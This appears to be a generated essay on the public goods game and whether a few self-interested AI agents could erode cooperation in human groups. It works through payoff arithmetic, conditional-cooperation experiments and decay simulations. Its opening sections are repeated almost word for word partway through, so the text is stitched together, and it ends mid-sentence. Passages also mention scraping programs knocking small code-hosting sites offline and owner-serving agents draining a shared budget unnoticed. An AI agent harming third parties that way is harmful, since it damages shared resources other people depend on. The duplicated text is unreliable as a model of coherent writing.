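# How a few self-interested AI agents could change cooperation in human groups

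## The public goods game and the question of selfish newcomers

A public good is something that everyone in a group can use, whether or not they helped to provide it. Clean air and free software are common examples. Everyone benefits from a public good, but each person does even better by letting others provide it. Economists study this conflict with the public goods game. Each member of a small group receives some money and decides how much to keep and how much to put in a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the money in the pot and divides it equally among all the members. A member who contributes nothing and still takes a share is called a free rider.

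Most of what economists know about the game comes from groups of people, but AI programs now take part in situations with much the same structure. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) observes that people increasingly delegate tasks to AI agents, and those agents meet other people's agents over shared codebases, calendars and budgets. Some of the damage has already happened outside the laboratory. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) mentions that programs gathering training data for language models knocked some small code-hosting websites offline by flooding them with requests. Nobody intended the outages, which happened because each program took what it could from a resource that others also needed.

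A mixed group includes both people and AI participants. A self-interested agent is an AI participant that acts to increase its own or its owner's payoff and gives no weight to the group's. The effect of one such agent on a mixed group depends first on the payoffs.

### One round with four players

In the standard version of the game, each member's payoff is

πᵢ = E − gᵢ + α × (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ)

Here E is the endowment, the money each member starts with, and gᵢ is the amount that member i contributes. The sum in brackets is the whole pot. The marginal per capita return, α, is the amount each member gets back for every unit anyone contributes. *Social Preferences, Beliefs and the Dynamics of Free Riding* (Fischbacher and Gächter, 2009) used groups of four, an endowment of 20 tokens and an α of 0.4. *Cooperation and Coordination When Others May Use AI* (Atella-Suri and Kube, 2026) used the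 same values, so the example uses them too.

If all four members contribute everything, the pot holds 80 tokens and each member gets 0.4 × 80 = 32. If nobody contributes, each keeps 20, which is 12 fewer. If one member free rides while the other three contribute everything, the pot holds 60 tokens and each member gets 24 from it. The free rider also kept the original 20, so he or she ends with 44, which is 12 more than under full cooperation. The group's total earnings fall from 128 tokens to 116.

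The conflict exists only when α lies between 1/n and 1, where n is the size of the group. With four members and a return of 0.4, each contributed token produces 1.6 tokens for the group, but the contributor gets back only 0.4. If the return were below 0.25, the group as a whole would lose tokens by contributing, and if it were above 1, contributors would get back more than they gave. *Smart contracts and reaction-function games* (2025) states formally that between these limits, full contribution maximises the group's total, while free riding is each player's dominant strategy, meaning that it earns the most whatever the others do.

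### Why a free rider leaves the incentive unchanged

The table gives one member's payoff for each number of other members who contribute all 20 tokens.

| Other members who give 20 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff from giving 20 | 8 | 16 | 24 | 32 |
| Payoff from keeping 20 | 20 | 28 | 36 | 44 |
| Cost of giving | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |

The bottom row is the same in every column because the loss from giving one more token doesn't depend on what the other members contribute. The giver gives up 1 from their private money and gets 0.4 back through the pot, a loss of 0.6. In general, each token contributed costs the giver 1 − α. *Coopshift* (2026), a study of cooperation among language models, gives a similar table for three players and a return of 0.6, where contributing one's single unit costs 0.4 in every column.

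Suppose an agent that always contributes nothing replaces a member who used to give everything. Each of the three people loses the 8 tokens they used to receive from that member's contribution. They may well be annoyed, but giving a token still costs them 0.6 tokens. A person who cared only about money would have contributed nothing in either case. Anyone who did contribute had some other reason, and the agent can change what they do only by affecting reasons of that sort. It can change what people believe about the rest of the group, offend their sense of fairness, or give them an example to imitate.

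*Promoting Cooperation in the Public Goods Game using Artificial Intelligent Agents* (Hintze and Adami, 2024) illustrates the same point with agents that always cooperate. In this computer simulation, a population of players evolved over thousands of generations, with the more successful strategies spreading. Hintze and Adami then replaced a share of each player's neighbours with the cooperating agents. However large that share was, the players themselves began to cooperate at the same multiplier. Total cooperation rose only because it included the agents' own contributions. Hintze and Adami did not simulate agents that always defect, though the same algebra applies to them. The simulated players respond only to payoffs, so the results isolate the monetary incentive and do not show how people would react.

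This result assumes that the agent replaces one of the four members. *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026) defines the marginal per capita return as the multiplier divided by the group size, so the return falls if the agent joins as a fifth member and the multiplier stays the same. With a multiplier of 1.6, it falls from 0.4 to 0.32, and a player loses 0.68 instead of 0.6 on each token contributed. A generous newcomer would lower the return by the same amount.

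In the linear public goods game, the pot grows in proportion to what people put in, so a free rider can't change the others' incentive to contribute. Atella-Suri and Kube also had their participants play a weakest-link game, in which the payoff is 20 minus one's own effort plus 1.6 times the lowest effort in the group. If the other three all choose 20, matching them earns 32 and choosing zero earns 20, so a selfish person has good reason to work. If one member is a program that always chooses zero, the bonus disappears for everyone and any effort is a pure loss. Real shared projects may resemble either game, so a report that "one bad member ruined the group" could mean that the member removed everyone's incentive to work, or that the others contributed less even though their incentives hadn't changed.

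In a game of many rounds, a selfish person may contribute early in the hope that others will reciprocate, and a program that never gives leaves one fewer player who might. Giving still costs 0.6 within the round, but the program changes what the person expects in later rounds, so it again affects their choice through their beliefs.

### What people respond to

Some people never contribute in these experiments, but many are conditional cooperators, who contribute more when others contribute more or when they expect them to. An AI agent's influence on these people depends on which of their motives for contributing it affects.

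Katuščák and Miklánek (2020), in *What Drives Conditional Cooperation in Public Good Games?*, tried to separate the motives. Participants in groups of four stated how much they would give for each possible average contribution by the other three. In the first version, the other members chose their own contributions. In the second, their contributions copied the choices of people outside the group, so they no longer revealed anyone's good or bad intentions. In the third, a computer set the contributions at random, which removed any example worth following. In the last, participants responded to random numbers unconnected to what the others gave, so any remaining response could not come from kindness, conformity or a dislike of unequal payoffs.

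Katuščák and Miklánek attribute about two thirds of the average response to residual causes such as confusion about the game and anchoring, the pull of an irrelevant number on a decision. Dislike of unequal payoffs explains about a quarter and conformity a tenth, while reciprocity explains almost none of it. These proportions come from one experiment with no feedback between decisions, so I would not apply them exactly to a group that plays for many rounds.

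## The public goods game and the question of selfish newcomers

A public good is something that everyone in a group can use, whether or not they helped to provide it, such as clean air or free software. Everyone gains when the good exists, but each person gains more by letting others provide it. Economists study this conflict with the public goods game. The members of a small group each receive some money and decide how much to keep and how much to put in a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot and divides it equally among all the members. A member who contributes nothing and still takes a share is called a free rider.

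Most of what economists know about the game comes from groups of people, but AI programs now take part in situations with much the same structure. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) observes that people increasingly delegate tasks to AI agents, which then encounter other people's agents in shared codebases, calendars and budgets. AI systems have already damaged shared resources outside the laboratory. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) mentions programs that gather training data for language models and accidentally knocked some small code-hosting websites offline by flooding them with requests.

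A mixed group is one in which people and AI participants act side by side. A self-interested agent is an AI participant that acts for its own or its owner's payoff and ignores the group's. The effect one such agent can have on a mixed group depends first on the payoffs.

### One round with four players

In the standard version of the game, each member's payoff is

πᵢ = E − gᵢ + α × (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ)

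Here E is the endowment, the money each member starts with, and gᵢ is the amount that member i contributes. The sum in brackets is the whole pot. The number α is the marginal per capita return, which is what each member gets back from one unit in the pot, whoever put it there. *Social Preferences, Beliefs and the Dynamics of Free Riding* (Fischbacher and Gächter, 2009) used groups of four, an endowment of 20 tokens and a return of 0.4. *Cooperation and Coordination When Others May Use AI* (Atella-Suri and Kube, 2026) used the same numbers, so the example uses them too.

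If all four members contribute everything, the pot holds 80 tokens and each member gets 0.4 × 80 = 32. If nobody contributes, each keeps 20. If one member free rides while the other three contribute everything, the pot holds 60 tokens and pays each member 24. The free rider also keeps the original 20 and so ends with 44. The group earns 116 tokens in total, down from 128 under full cooperation, but the free rider earns 12 more.

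The conflict exists only when α, the return each member receives per token contributed, lies between 1/n and 1, where n is the size of the group. In a group of four with a return of 0.4, one contributed token produces 1.6 tokens for the group, of which the contributor gets back 0.4. If the return were below 0.25, the group would lose tokens by contributing, and if it were above 1, contributors would profit from their own contributions. Between those limits, according to *Smart contracts and reaction-function games* (2025), full contribution maximises the group's total, but free riding is each player's dominant strategy, meaning it earns them the most whatever the others do.

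### Why a free rider leaves the incentive unchanged

The table gives one member's payoff for each number of other members who contribute all 20 tokens, with the rest giving nothing.

| Other members who give 20 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff from giving 20 | 8 | 16 | 24 | 32 |
| Payoff from keeping 20 | 20 | 28 | 36 | 44 |
| Cost of giving | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |

The bottom row is the same in every column because giving one more token takes 1 from the giver's private money and returns 0.4 through the pot, a loss of 0.6 regardless of what the other members contribute. In general, each token contributed costs the giver 1 − α. *Coopshift* (2026), a study of cooperation among language models, has a similar table for three players and a return of 0.6, where contributing a player's single unit costs 0.4 in every column.

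Suppose an agent that always contributes nothing replaces a member who used to give everything. Each of the three people loses 8 tokens, their share of the missing contribution, but giving a token still costs them 0.6. A person who cared only about money would therefore contribute nothing with or without the agent. People who do contribute have other reasons, and the agent can change their behavior only through reasons of that kind. It can change what they believe about the rest of the group, offend their sense of fairness, or give them an example to imitate.

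Hintze and Adami (2024), in *Promoting Cooperation in the Public Goods Game using Artificial Intelligent Agents*, simulated a population of players that evolved over thousands of generations, with the more successful strategies spreading. They replaced a share of each player's neighbours with agents that always cooperated. The players began to cooperate at the same multiplier however many agents surrounded them. Total cooperation rose, but only because it included the agents' own contributions. Hintze and Adami did not run this test with agents that always defect, though the same algebra applies to them. The simulated players respond only to payoffs, so the simulation isolates the monetary incentive and does not show how people would react.

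The argument assumes that the agent takes one of the group's four existing places. *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026) defines the marginal per capita return as the multiplier divided by the group size, so if the agent joins as a fifth member and the multiplier stays at 1.6, the return falls from 0.4 to 0.32. The net cost of contributing a token then rises from 0.6 to 0.68. A generous newcomer would have the same effect.

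It also matters that the pot in the public goods game grows in proportion to what people put in. Atella-Suri and Kube also had participants play the weakest-link game, in which the payoff is 20 minus one's own effort plus 1.6 times the lowest effort in the group. If the other three all choose 20, a player earns 32 by matching them and 20 by choosing zero, so even a selfish person has good reason to work. If one member is a program that always chooses zero, the bonus disappears for everyone and each hour of effort is a pure loss. A single member can therefore remove the others' incentive to work, which no free rider can do in the linear public goods game. Real shared projects may resemble either game.

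In a game of many rounds, a selfish person may contribute early in the hope that others will contribute in return, and a program that never gives leaves one fewer player who might do so. Giving still costs 0.6 within the round, but the program changes what the person expects in later rounds, so it again affects the person's choice through their beliefs.

### What people respond to

People do contribute in these experiments, though some never give anything. Many are conditional cooperators, who contribute more when others contribute more or when they expect them to. An agent's influence depends on which of their motives it affects.

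In *What Drives Conditional Cooperation in Public Good Games?*, Katuščák and Miklánek (2020) tried to separate the motives behind conditional cooperation. Participants in groups of four stated how much they would give for each possible average contribution by the other three. In the first version, the other members chose their own contributions. In the second, their contributions copied the choices of people outside the group, so they no longer revealed a fellow member's good or bad intentions. In the third, a computer set the contributions at random, which removed any example worth following. In the last, participants responded to random numbers unconnected to what the others gave, so kindness, conformity or a dislike of unequal payoffs could not explain any response.

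Katuščák and Miklánek attribute about two thirds of the average effect to residual causes such as confusion about the game and anchoring, the pull of an irrelevant number on a decision. Dislike of unequal payoffs accounts for about a quarter and conformity for a tenth, while reciprocity plays almost no part. The exact proportions come from one experiment with no feedback between decisions, and they may not carry over to a group that plays for many rounds. Still, some of what looks like a reaction to a free rider in the laboratory may be misunderstanding of the game.

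In the four-player example, a contributor motivated by fairness can close the gap between her 24 tokens and the free rider's 44 by keeping her own 20. The pot then holds 40, and she and the free rider both end with 36. The two remaining contributors drop to 16 each and may resent both of them.

Groups also have social norms, which are shared patterns of behaviour that rest on two kinds of expectation. In *The Grammar of Society*, the philosopher Bicchieri calls people's beliefs about what others do empirical expectations, and their beliefs about what others think one should do normative expectations. People who hold both will often follow the norm even when it leaves them somewhat worse off. But on Bicchieri's account, someone who stops expecting enough others to conform goes back to playing the original game selfishly.

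A norm can change how people behave even when the monetary payoffs stay the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) describes a two-player game in which, without a norm, each player would most like to defect while the other cooperates. With a norm of cooperation and the expectations that go with it, each ranks mutual cooperation highest and mutual defection next. Both outcomes are then stable, because neither player wants to be the only one to cooperate or defect. Which one they reach depends on what they expect of each other.

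The theory doesn't specify how many defectors a norm can survive, because people differ in how many followers they consider enough. According to the encyclopedia, a single newcomer who breaks a community's strict norms of honesty meets hostility and perhaps exclusion, whereas a large group of thieves would eventually destroy the expectation of honesty, and the norm with it. A few self-interested AI agents fall between these cases, with the added difficulty that people may not count a machine among the "others" whose conduct they use to judge what is normal. Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026), in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, address this question by placing one program in a group with three people and telling some groups that it is human and others that it is an AI.

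### What "self-interested" means for a program

The AI participants in this research are of three kinds, and the word "self-interested" fits each of them differently.

A bot is a program that plays by a fixed, simple rule. Mutzner and colleagues used bots that contributed everything, contributed nothing, or matched the group's average from the round before. Suri and Watts (2011), in *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments*, placed programs that gave everything or nothing in networks of 24 players. A bot has no interests, so calling the one that never contributes selfish means only that it plays as a money-maximising person would under the same rules. If the return rose above 1, that person would start contributing, but the bot would still give nothing. The bot's earnings may also go to no one, which matters if people object to free riders because somebody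 profits at their expense. Katuščák and Miklánek mention the criticism that participants in earlier experiments with computer players may have been unsure who, if anyone, collected the payoffs.

A language-model agent gets its choices from a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. Researchers have to measure how selfish such an agent is, and its selfishness may come from the model's training or from an instruction. Willis and colleagues asked three models to write strategies under descriptions such as "selfish" and "opportunistic", or "altruistic" and "prosocial", and then had each model turn its own strategies into code. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) examines whether such agents adjust to the players around them or fall back on fixed habits, which would make them hard to tell from bots. In one of its designs, a single model plays with five scripted partners. It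 is also unclear whose payoff counts as the agent's own. *Social Priors* (2026) separately measures how strongly a model favours helping its user, a third party and itself.

An agent acting for an owner also usually runs on a language model, but its gains go to a person or a company. It is self-interested if it serves that owner and gives no weight to anyone else, even if nobody told it to be selfish. In one setting built by Paliskara and colleagues, between 4 and 16 researchers, who have their own goals but no shared one, each give an agent a list of jobs. All the agents draw on one overnight computing budget that is too small for all the work. Willis and colleagues describe a similar case, in which many assistants share an online service with limited capacity. Each assistant can use the service heavily for its own user or hold back so that the service stays fast for everyone. These decisions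 come too quickly for users to approve one by one, so an owner may set a general policy and never notice how much the agent takes from others.

### What would count as an effect

When an agent that gives nothing replaces a full contributor, the pot shrinks from 80 tokens to 60 even if the three people give as much as before. The open question is whether a few such agents can also lead people in the group to give less than they would have without them. If so, it matters whether contributions recover once the agents leave, and whether people go on to treat other humans worse.

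People might respond to the low total in the pot as they would to any free rider, or they might give less before any agent has acted because of what they expect from machines. Habits from dealing with machines might also carry over to human partners, which is called spillover. Groups could try to protect themselves with punishment, rewards, exclusion, rules, or agents that reciprocate cooperation.

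## Why contributions fall when the game is repeated

When a group plays the public goods game for several rounds, people usually start by contributing a good part of their money and then give less and less. *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation* (Burton-Chellew and Guérin, 2022) cites a comparison of 237 games in which contributions fell by an average of 2.4 percentage points of the endowment per round. This happens in all-human groups, so a decline in a group with an AI free rider doesn't by itself show that the agent did any harm. How much an agent could add to the decline depends on why people give less over time, and economists still disagree about that.

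### How researchers measure conditional cooperation

The simplest test would be to ask people what they expect others to give and compare that with what they give themselves. Gächter's (2007) survey of the evidence, *Conditional Cooperation*, explains why this comparison can mislead. If a free rider and a conditional cooperator both expect others to give nothing, both will give nothing, so the comparison can't distinguish them. People may also assume that others resemble them, in which case a generous person expects generosity because she is generous herself, and her expectation doesn't explain why she gives.

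Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, avoided these problems with a variant of the strategy method, in which participants state in advance what they would do in every possible situation. Participants played the four-player game described earlier. Each first chose a contribution without knowing what the others would do. They then filled in a 21-row table, stating how much they would contribute for each average the other three might give, from 0 to 20 tokens.

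Both decisions could affect their earnings. After everyone had finished, a participant threw a four-sided die to pick one member of each group. That member's contribution came from the table, while the other three gave their ordinary contributions. Suppose those three gave 4, 6 and 8 tokens, an average of 6, and the fourth member had written 5 in the row for 6. The pot then holds 23 tokens, and she earns 15 + 0.4 × 23 = 24.2. If she had written zero, she would have earned 27.2. Everyone played only once, so nobody could profit from a reputation for generosity. A person who cared only about money would therefore have written zero in all 21 rows.

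Thirteen of the 44 students did exactly that. Another 22 were conditional cooperators, whose entries rose with the others' average contribution. Six had hump-shaped tables, roughly matching the others up to about 10 tokens and then giving less as the others gave more. Only four students matched the others exactly in every row. Among the conditional cooperators, just 12 percent of the entries were higher than what the others gave. Fischbacher and colleagues described this as conditional cooperation with a self-serving bias, and predicted that it would make contributions spiral downwards in a repeated game.

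### From the tables to ten rounds of play

Fischbacher and Gächter tested this prediction on 140 students in Zurich, in a study published in 2010. Each student filled in the same kind of table and also played ten rounds of the ordinary game. The table came first in half of the sessions and last in the other half. A computer reshuffled the groups after every round to limit the value of a reputation. In each round, the students also guessed what the other three would give on average, with a small payment for accuracy, and then learned their group's total.

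The mix of types was close to that of the earlier experiment.

| Type | 2001 (44 students) | 2010 (140 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional cooperators | 50% | 55% |
| Free riders | 30% | 23% |
| Hump-shaped, or "triangle", contributors | 14% | 12% |
| Other patterns | 7% | 10% |

Atella-Suri and Kube found in 2026 that the share of conditional cooperators also stays stable when others may use AI.

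Contributions began at about 8 tokens and fell by roughly 0.6 tokens per round. People's expectations of what others would contribute fell too, in all six sessions. People may either have lost faith in each other and contributed less as a result, or have contributed less first and then lowered their expectations to fit what they saw.

To separate the two, Fischbacher and Gächter first estimated how the students revised their beliefs:

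new belief = 0.415 × what the others just gave + 0.569 × old belief + 0.118

A student who had expected the others to give 10 tokens and saw them give 6 would expect about 8.3 in the next round. Students therefore moved their beliefs less than half of the way toward what they had just seen. They did this in much the same way in the first five rounds as in the last five.

Each student's contribution depended partly on what she believed others would give and partly on the amount her table listed for that belief. Most students gave somewhat more than the listed amount, especially early on. Fischbacher and Gächter suggest that some of them gave generously at the start in the hope of raising what others expected and gave.

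They then simulated the ten rounds, changing one assumption at a time. In the simplest version, players contributed exactly what they expected the others to contribute, and expected the others to repeat their last contributions. Contributions stayed at 8 tokens, as they must under those assumptions. When players still matched their beliefs exactly but revised them by the estimated rule, contributions barely moved. They could fall by at most 14 percent of their starting level over nine rounds, so people do not seem to grow pessimistic on their own.

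Contributions fell once the simulated players used the students' real tables. When the players also used the estimated belief rule, the simulation closely followed the actual averages. When their beliefs instead jumped straight to the last observed contribution, simulated contributions fell much faster than the real ones, so the gradual change in the students' beliefs slowed the decline.

Fischbacher and Gächter also replaced the different types with identical players who followed the average table, giving 0.956 tokens plus 0.425 times what the others gave. None of these players was a free rider, but contributions still fell at almost the same pace until the last few rounds. They concluded that cooperation decays mainly because people want to give somewhat less than others do. Each person sees the others' contributions, gives a bit less, and so lowers what everyone else sees next. Free riders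 speed up this decline.

This result is in some tension with experiments that sorted people by how much they gave. In an earlier version of the paper, Fischbacher and Gächter cite several in which contributions largely stabilised after the experimenters moved free riders into groups of their own. But besides having fewer free riders, the groups of high contributors probably had more people who matched others fully, and in the simulations exact matching was enough to keep contributions steady.

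### Do people simply learn the game?

The tables may partly reflect how well people understand the game, whereas the explanation so far treats them as a record of what people want. Someone who wrongly believes that contributing earns her more money when others contribute would, out of self-interest, fill in a table in which she gives more as others give more. She would then give less as she learned over the rounds that she was wrong. Katuščák and Miklánek's finding that people respond even to random numbers gives this idea some support.

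Burton-Chellew and Guérin tested why contributions fall by changing what people saw after each round. Their 616 participants in Lausanne played nine rounds in fixed groups of four, with the usual endowment and return. Some groups saw only what the other members had contributed, some only their own earnings, some both and some neither. Contributions fell from 49 to 18 percent of the endowment among people who saw only their earnings, and from 47 to 29 percent among those who saw only contributions.

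Contributions fell 1.5 percentage points per round faster when players were shown their own earnings as well as the others' contributions than when they were shown the contributions alone. Anyone who understands the game can work out her own earnings from the others' contributions, so displaying them would give her no new information. People seem to have been learning from their earnings something they could already have worked out from the rules.

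Before the main game, each participant had also played one round with computers that chose at random. Participants knew that no other person could gain from their contributions, but 82 percent still contributed something. Near the end, Burton-Chellew and Guérin asked whether someone who wants to maximise her earnings in a single round should take the others' contributions into account. Only 25 percent gave the right answer, which is no, because each token she contributes costs her 0.6 whatever the others do.

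These results show widespread misunderstanding, but they are weaker evidence that people ignore each other. Contributions fell 0.9 percentage points per round faster among people who saw only the others' choices than among people who saw nothing. That difference was not statistically significant, but only 21 groups saw nothing, and the confidence interval includes a difference of about 2.2 points per round, so the experiment could have missed a sizeable reaction to others.

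Andreozzi, Ploner and Saral (2020), in *The stability of conditional cooperation*, found a different weakness in the standard account, which assumes that people's tables stay the same while their beliefs change. They had 134 people play ten rounds of a two-person game with changing partners. A player could transfer 0, 50 or 100 tokens, which the experimenters tripled, and the partner then had the same choice. In every round, each person stated a reply to each of the three possible transfers.

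At the start, 67 percent of people were conditional cooperators of some kind. Of those who exactly matched every transfer in the first round, only 30 percent still favoured that strategy in the last five rounds. Of the unconditional defectors, who began by returning nothing in every case, 77 percent kept doing so. Many exact matchers became unconditional defectors, and almost nobody changed in the opposite direction. The change is hard to predict at the start, because the people most likely to abandon their first answers had given ones that looked sensible.

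Andreozzi and colleagues consider three reasons for the change. People may have learned that reciprocating costs money. They may have discovered that others would not reciprocate, and stopped doing so themselves. Or they may have cooperated early because they could meet the same people again, and stopped as the end approached. In half the sessions, players who moved first saw their partner's full set of replies, which should have made selfish people easier to spot. Showing them the replies made no detectable difference, which favours the first reason over the second.

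Other experiments count against confusion as the main cause. Granulo, Kerschreiter and Kocher (2023), in *Cooperation and confusion in public goods games*, told some participants which strategies maximise their own income and the group's. This had no statistically significant effect on their tables, their contributions or their beliefs. Telling people the answer apparently did little, while showing them their earnings round by round did a good deal, which is hard for both sides to explain. Bayer, Renner and Sausgruber (2012), in *Confusion and Learning in the Voluntary Contributions Game*, compared the standard game with one in which players had limited information. They concluded that simple learning can't produce the pattern of contributions that economists attribute to conditional cooperators.

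In *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) let participants start only after they had correctly answered every question in a quiz about the incentives. On a further test, no more than 4 percent misunderstood the game. In *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024) object that 74 percent of the participants in the second of the two experiments still got a different question wrong, which asked whether the best contribution depends on what others give. Some people may know that the game lasts one round and still imagine that their choice can influence the others within it.

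Fosgaard and Wengström (2024) point out in *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior* that the participants also gave substantial amounts to computers. Wang and colleagues suggest that people follow social norms even when their partners are machines. If they are right, giving to a computer is a poor test of confusion, and some people bring ordinary habits of cooperation into a group with AI agents.

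People also respond to others' giving outside the laboratory, where misunderstanding a payoff formula can't explain their behavior. Gächter describes an experiment at the University of Zurich in which students chose whether to donate to two student funds when they registered. Those told that 64 percent of others had donated in the past were more likely to give than those told 46 percent. Visitors to a museum in New Zealand gave more when a transparent donation box already had money in it. In both cases, people may have been copying others or taking others' gifts as a sign of a good cause.

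Contributions can rebound after a restart, which is another argument against learning as the only explanation for the decline. Fischbacher and Gächter cite a 1988 experiment in which the economist James Andreoni restarted the game after contributions had declined, and people began to cooperate again. If they had learned that giving loses money, they should not have forgotten it after a restart. *Investigating the Restart Effect in Social Dilemmas*, the abstract of a talk, offers another explanation, that self-interested people with mistaken beliefs about the payoffs see the restart as a fresh opportunity.

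Both processes probably operate in most of these experiments. People can learn that each token they contribute costs them 0.6 whether or not their group includes an AI free rider, but those who respond to others have a new reason to give less when one member always contributes nothing. Researchers therefore have to compare groups that contain the agent with similar groups that don't, or they may attribute to the agent a decline that would have happened anyway.

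### Differing expectations

Contributions might also start to fall because people who are equally willing to match others begin with different expectations of what others will give. The optimists give a lot at first, then cut back when they find that others gave less than they expected. Andreozzi and colleagues attribute this explanation to *Belief heterogeneity and contributions decay among conditional cooperators in public goods games* (Chaudhuri, Paichayontvijit and Smith, 2017).

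Disappointment of this kind is not enough to lower the average. Suppose four people exactly match the average they see others give, and two optimists start at 16 tokens while two pessimists start at 4. Each optimist sees the other three give an average of 8, so gives 8 in the next round. Each pessimist sees an average of 12, so gives 12. The group's average stays at 10 because the pessimists were pleasantly surprised by as much as the optimists were disappointed.

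For the average to fall, people must react more strongly to bad news than to good. If the optimists drop to 8 and the pessimists stay at 4, the average falls to 6 in a single round. Fischbacher and Gächter's simulations did not include this uneven reaction. They started from the students' differing first-round beliefs, and contributions held steady as long as the players matched exactly.

People's beliefs about their partners partly explain who cooperates. In the experiment by Andreozzi and colleagues, people who expected a partner to return 10 tokens more in response to a full transfer were about 40 percent more likely to be conditional cooperators. But after accounting for beliefs, people became about 17 percent less likely to choose a conditionally cooperative strategy with each round, so something else drives much of the decline.

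### Adding an agent that never gives

Simple arithmetic shows how a free-riding agent could speed up the decline. Suppose everyone understands the game, and each person gives 10 tokens in the first round and then 90% of the other members' average contribution from the previous round. The table shows what each person gives over five rounds.

| Group | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
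|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 people | 10 | 9 | 8.1 | 7.3 | 6.6 |
| 3 people and 1 agent that gives zero | 10 | 6 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 1.3 |
| 19 people and 1 agent that gives zero | 10 | 8.5 | 7.3 | 6.2 | 5.3 |

In the group of four with an agent, each person sees two people who gave 10 and an agent that gave nothing. The average is 6.7, and each person gives 0.9 of that, which is 6. In the next round, each person sees two contributions of 6 and another zero, and so gives 3.6. Each time, the agent's zero lowers an average that has already fallen because people cut their contributions in response to earlier zeros.

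With m such agents in a group of n, each person sees n − 1 other members, of whom n − m − 1 are people. Contributions are therefore multiplied in every round by

0.9 × (n − m − 1) / (n − 1)

With one agent, this factor is 0.6 in a group of four and about 0.85 in a group of 20. With two agents in a group of four, it is 0.3, so the two people's contributions fall from 10 tokens to 3 and then to 0.9.

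The same formula works for other rates of matching if the new rate replaces 0.9. At a rate of 1, a group with only people would keep giving 10 tokens indefinitely. With one agent in a group of four, the people's contributions would fall to 6.7, 4.4, 3.0 and 2.0 over the next four rounds. Fischbacher and Gächter showed that cooperation can decay without any free riders, but a single persistent free rider can also destroy cooperation that would otherwise have been stable.

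The fall is this steep because of some strong assumptions, one of which is that people almost fully match the average contribution they see. The agent's contribution of zero lowers the average that a person sees after the first round by 3.3 tokens. Someone who matches at a rate of 0.9 then gives 3 tokens less, while someone with the 0.425 slope of the average table in Zurich gives only 1.4 less. Later experiments with free-riding bots measured this responsiveness directly.

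The calculation also leaves out habit, because it assumes that people remember only the last round. If they instead give 0.9 of what they expect others to give, and revise their expectations by the rule that Fischbacher and Gächter estimated, three people with an agent each give 10, 8.3, 6.9, 5.7 and 4.8 tokens over five rounds, while four people without one each give 10, 9.5, 9.1, 8.7 and 8.3. The agent still lowers each person's contribution by 3.5 tokens in the fifth round, but contributions remain far from zero.

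The example also includes no one who gives regardless of what the others do. If one of the three people always contributes 10 tokens, the other two each give 10, 6, 4.8, 4.4 and 4.3 tokens over the first five rounds, then level off just below 4.3. This one person's giving keeps the others' contributions from falling to zero, though it costs her tokens.

In this arithmetic, contributions also don't recover once the agent is gone. If a fourth person who behaved like the others replaced the agent after the fifth round, all four would continue from about 1.3 tokens and their contributions would keep falling. The rebound in Andreoni's experiment suggests that people are less bound by the previous round than this. A visible change, such as an announcement that an agent has left, might work as a restart, but only if people believed that the others would also see it as one.

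## When a selfish minority decides the outcome

The arithmetic for a group with one free-riding agent assumed that people match each other at a fixed rate. Real people may think ahead, and some care about fairness while others care only about money. In *When Does "Economic Man" Dominate Social Behavior?*, Camerer and Fehr (2006) argue that the outcome in such a mixed group depends on the incentives its members create for each other. A selfish minority can lead a fair-minded majority to stop cooperating if its behaviour gives the majority a reason to copy it. A fair-minded minority can also get a selfish majority to cooperate, provided that the selfish members gain by doing so.

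### Two people and the order of moves

Suppose two people each have £10 and can do each other a favour, which costs the giver £3 and is worth £7 to the receiver. If both do the favour, each ends with £14, and if neither does, each keeps £10. If only one does, that person ends with £7 and the other with £17. Blanco, Engelmann and Normann (2010) used a game with these payoffs in *A Within-Subject Analysis of Other-Regarding Preferences*.

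Ann cares only about money. Ben gladly returns a favour but resents helping someone who does nothing for him. If they choose at the same time, Ann refuses, because refusing earns her £3 more whatever Ben does. Ben knows what Ann is like, so he refuses too, and each ends up with £10.

Ann now chooses first while Ben watches. If she does the favour, Ben returns it and she ends with £14. If she refuses, he refuses too, and she ends with £10. Ann therefore does the favour, though she is as selfish as before.

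Ann doesn't need to be sure that Ben will return the favour. If a share p of possible partners would return it, going first earns her 14p + 7(1 − p) on average. That exceeds £10 once p is above 3/7, or about 43 percent, so a minority of fair-minded people can be enough to make selfish first movers cooperate. *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (Fehr and Schmidt, 1999) derives the effect of the order of moves and cites experiments in which first movers cooperated much more often than people who chose simultaneously. An AI agent that maximises its owner's earnings would have the same reason to go first, but a bot that always refuses would still refuse.

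### Why fair-minded people copy selfish ones

Fehr and Schmidt's clearest example of the downward pull comes from bargaining. One person offers a share of some money to another, who can accept it, or reject it and leave both with nothing. People often reject low offers, which costs them a little and the unfair proposer a lot. But if several people compete for the same share, rejecting it achieves nothing once anyone else accepts. Even someone who hates the offer then does better to accept, because the split will be unequal anyway and she might at least get some of the money.

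Fehr and Schmidt estimate from other bargaining experiments that about 30 percent of people don't mind earning less than others. At that rate, a group of five responders has an 83 percent chance of including at least one such person. In an experiment with five responders, 71 percent of players were willing to accept an offer of zero by the final round.

The responders may care about fairness as much as ever, even though their behaviour looks selfish. In a later survey, *The Economics of Fairness, Reciprocity and Altruism*, Fehr and Schmidt (2006) make this point about competitive markets, where acting on a concern for others can be impossible or enormously expensive. People who stop contributing when their group includes an AI free rider may likewise have the same preferences as before but no longer have the chance to act on them.

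### The condition for a public good

To find out how many free riders it takes to end cooperation, Fehr and Schmidt assume that people dislike unequal payoffs, and dislike being behind at least as much as being ahead. Each member's satisfaction, or utility, is

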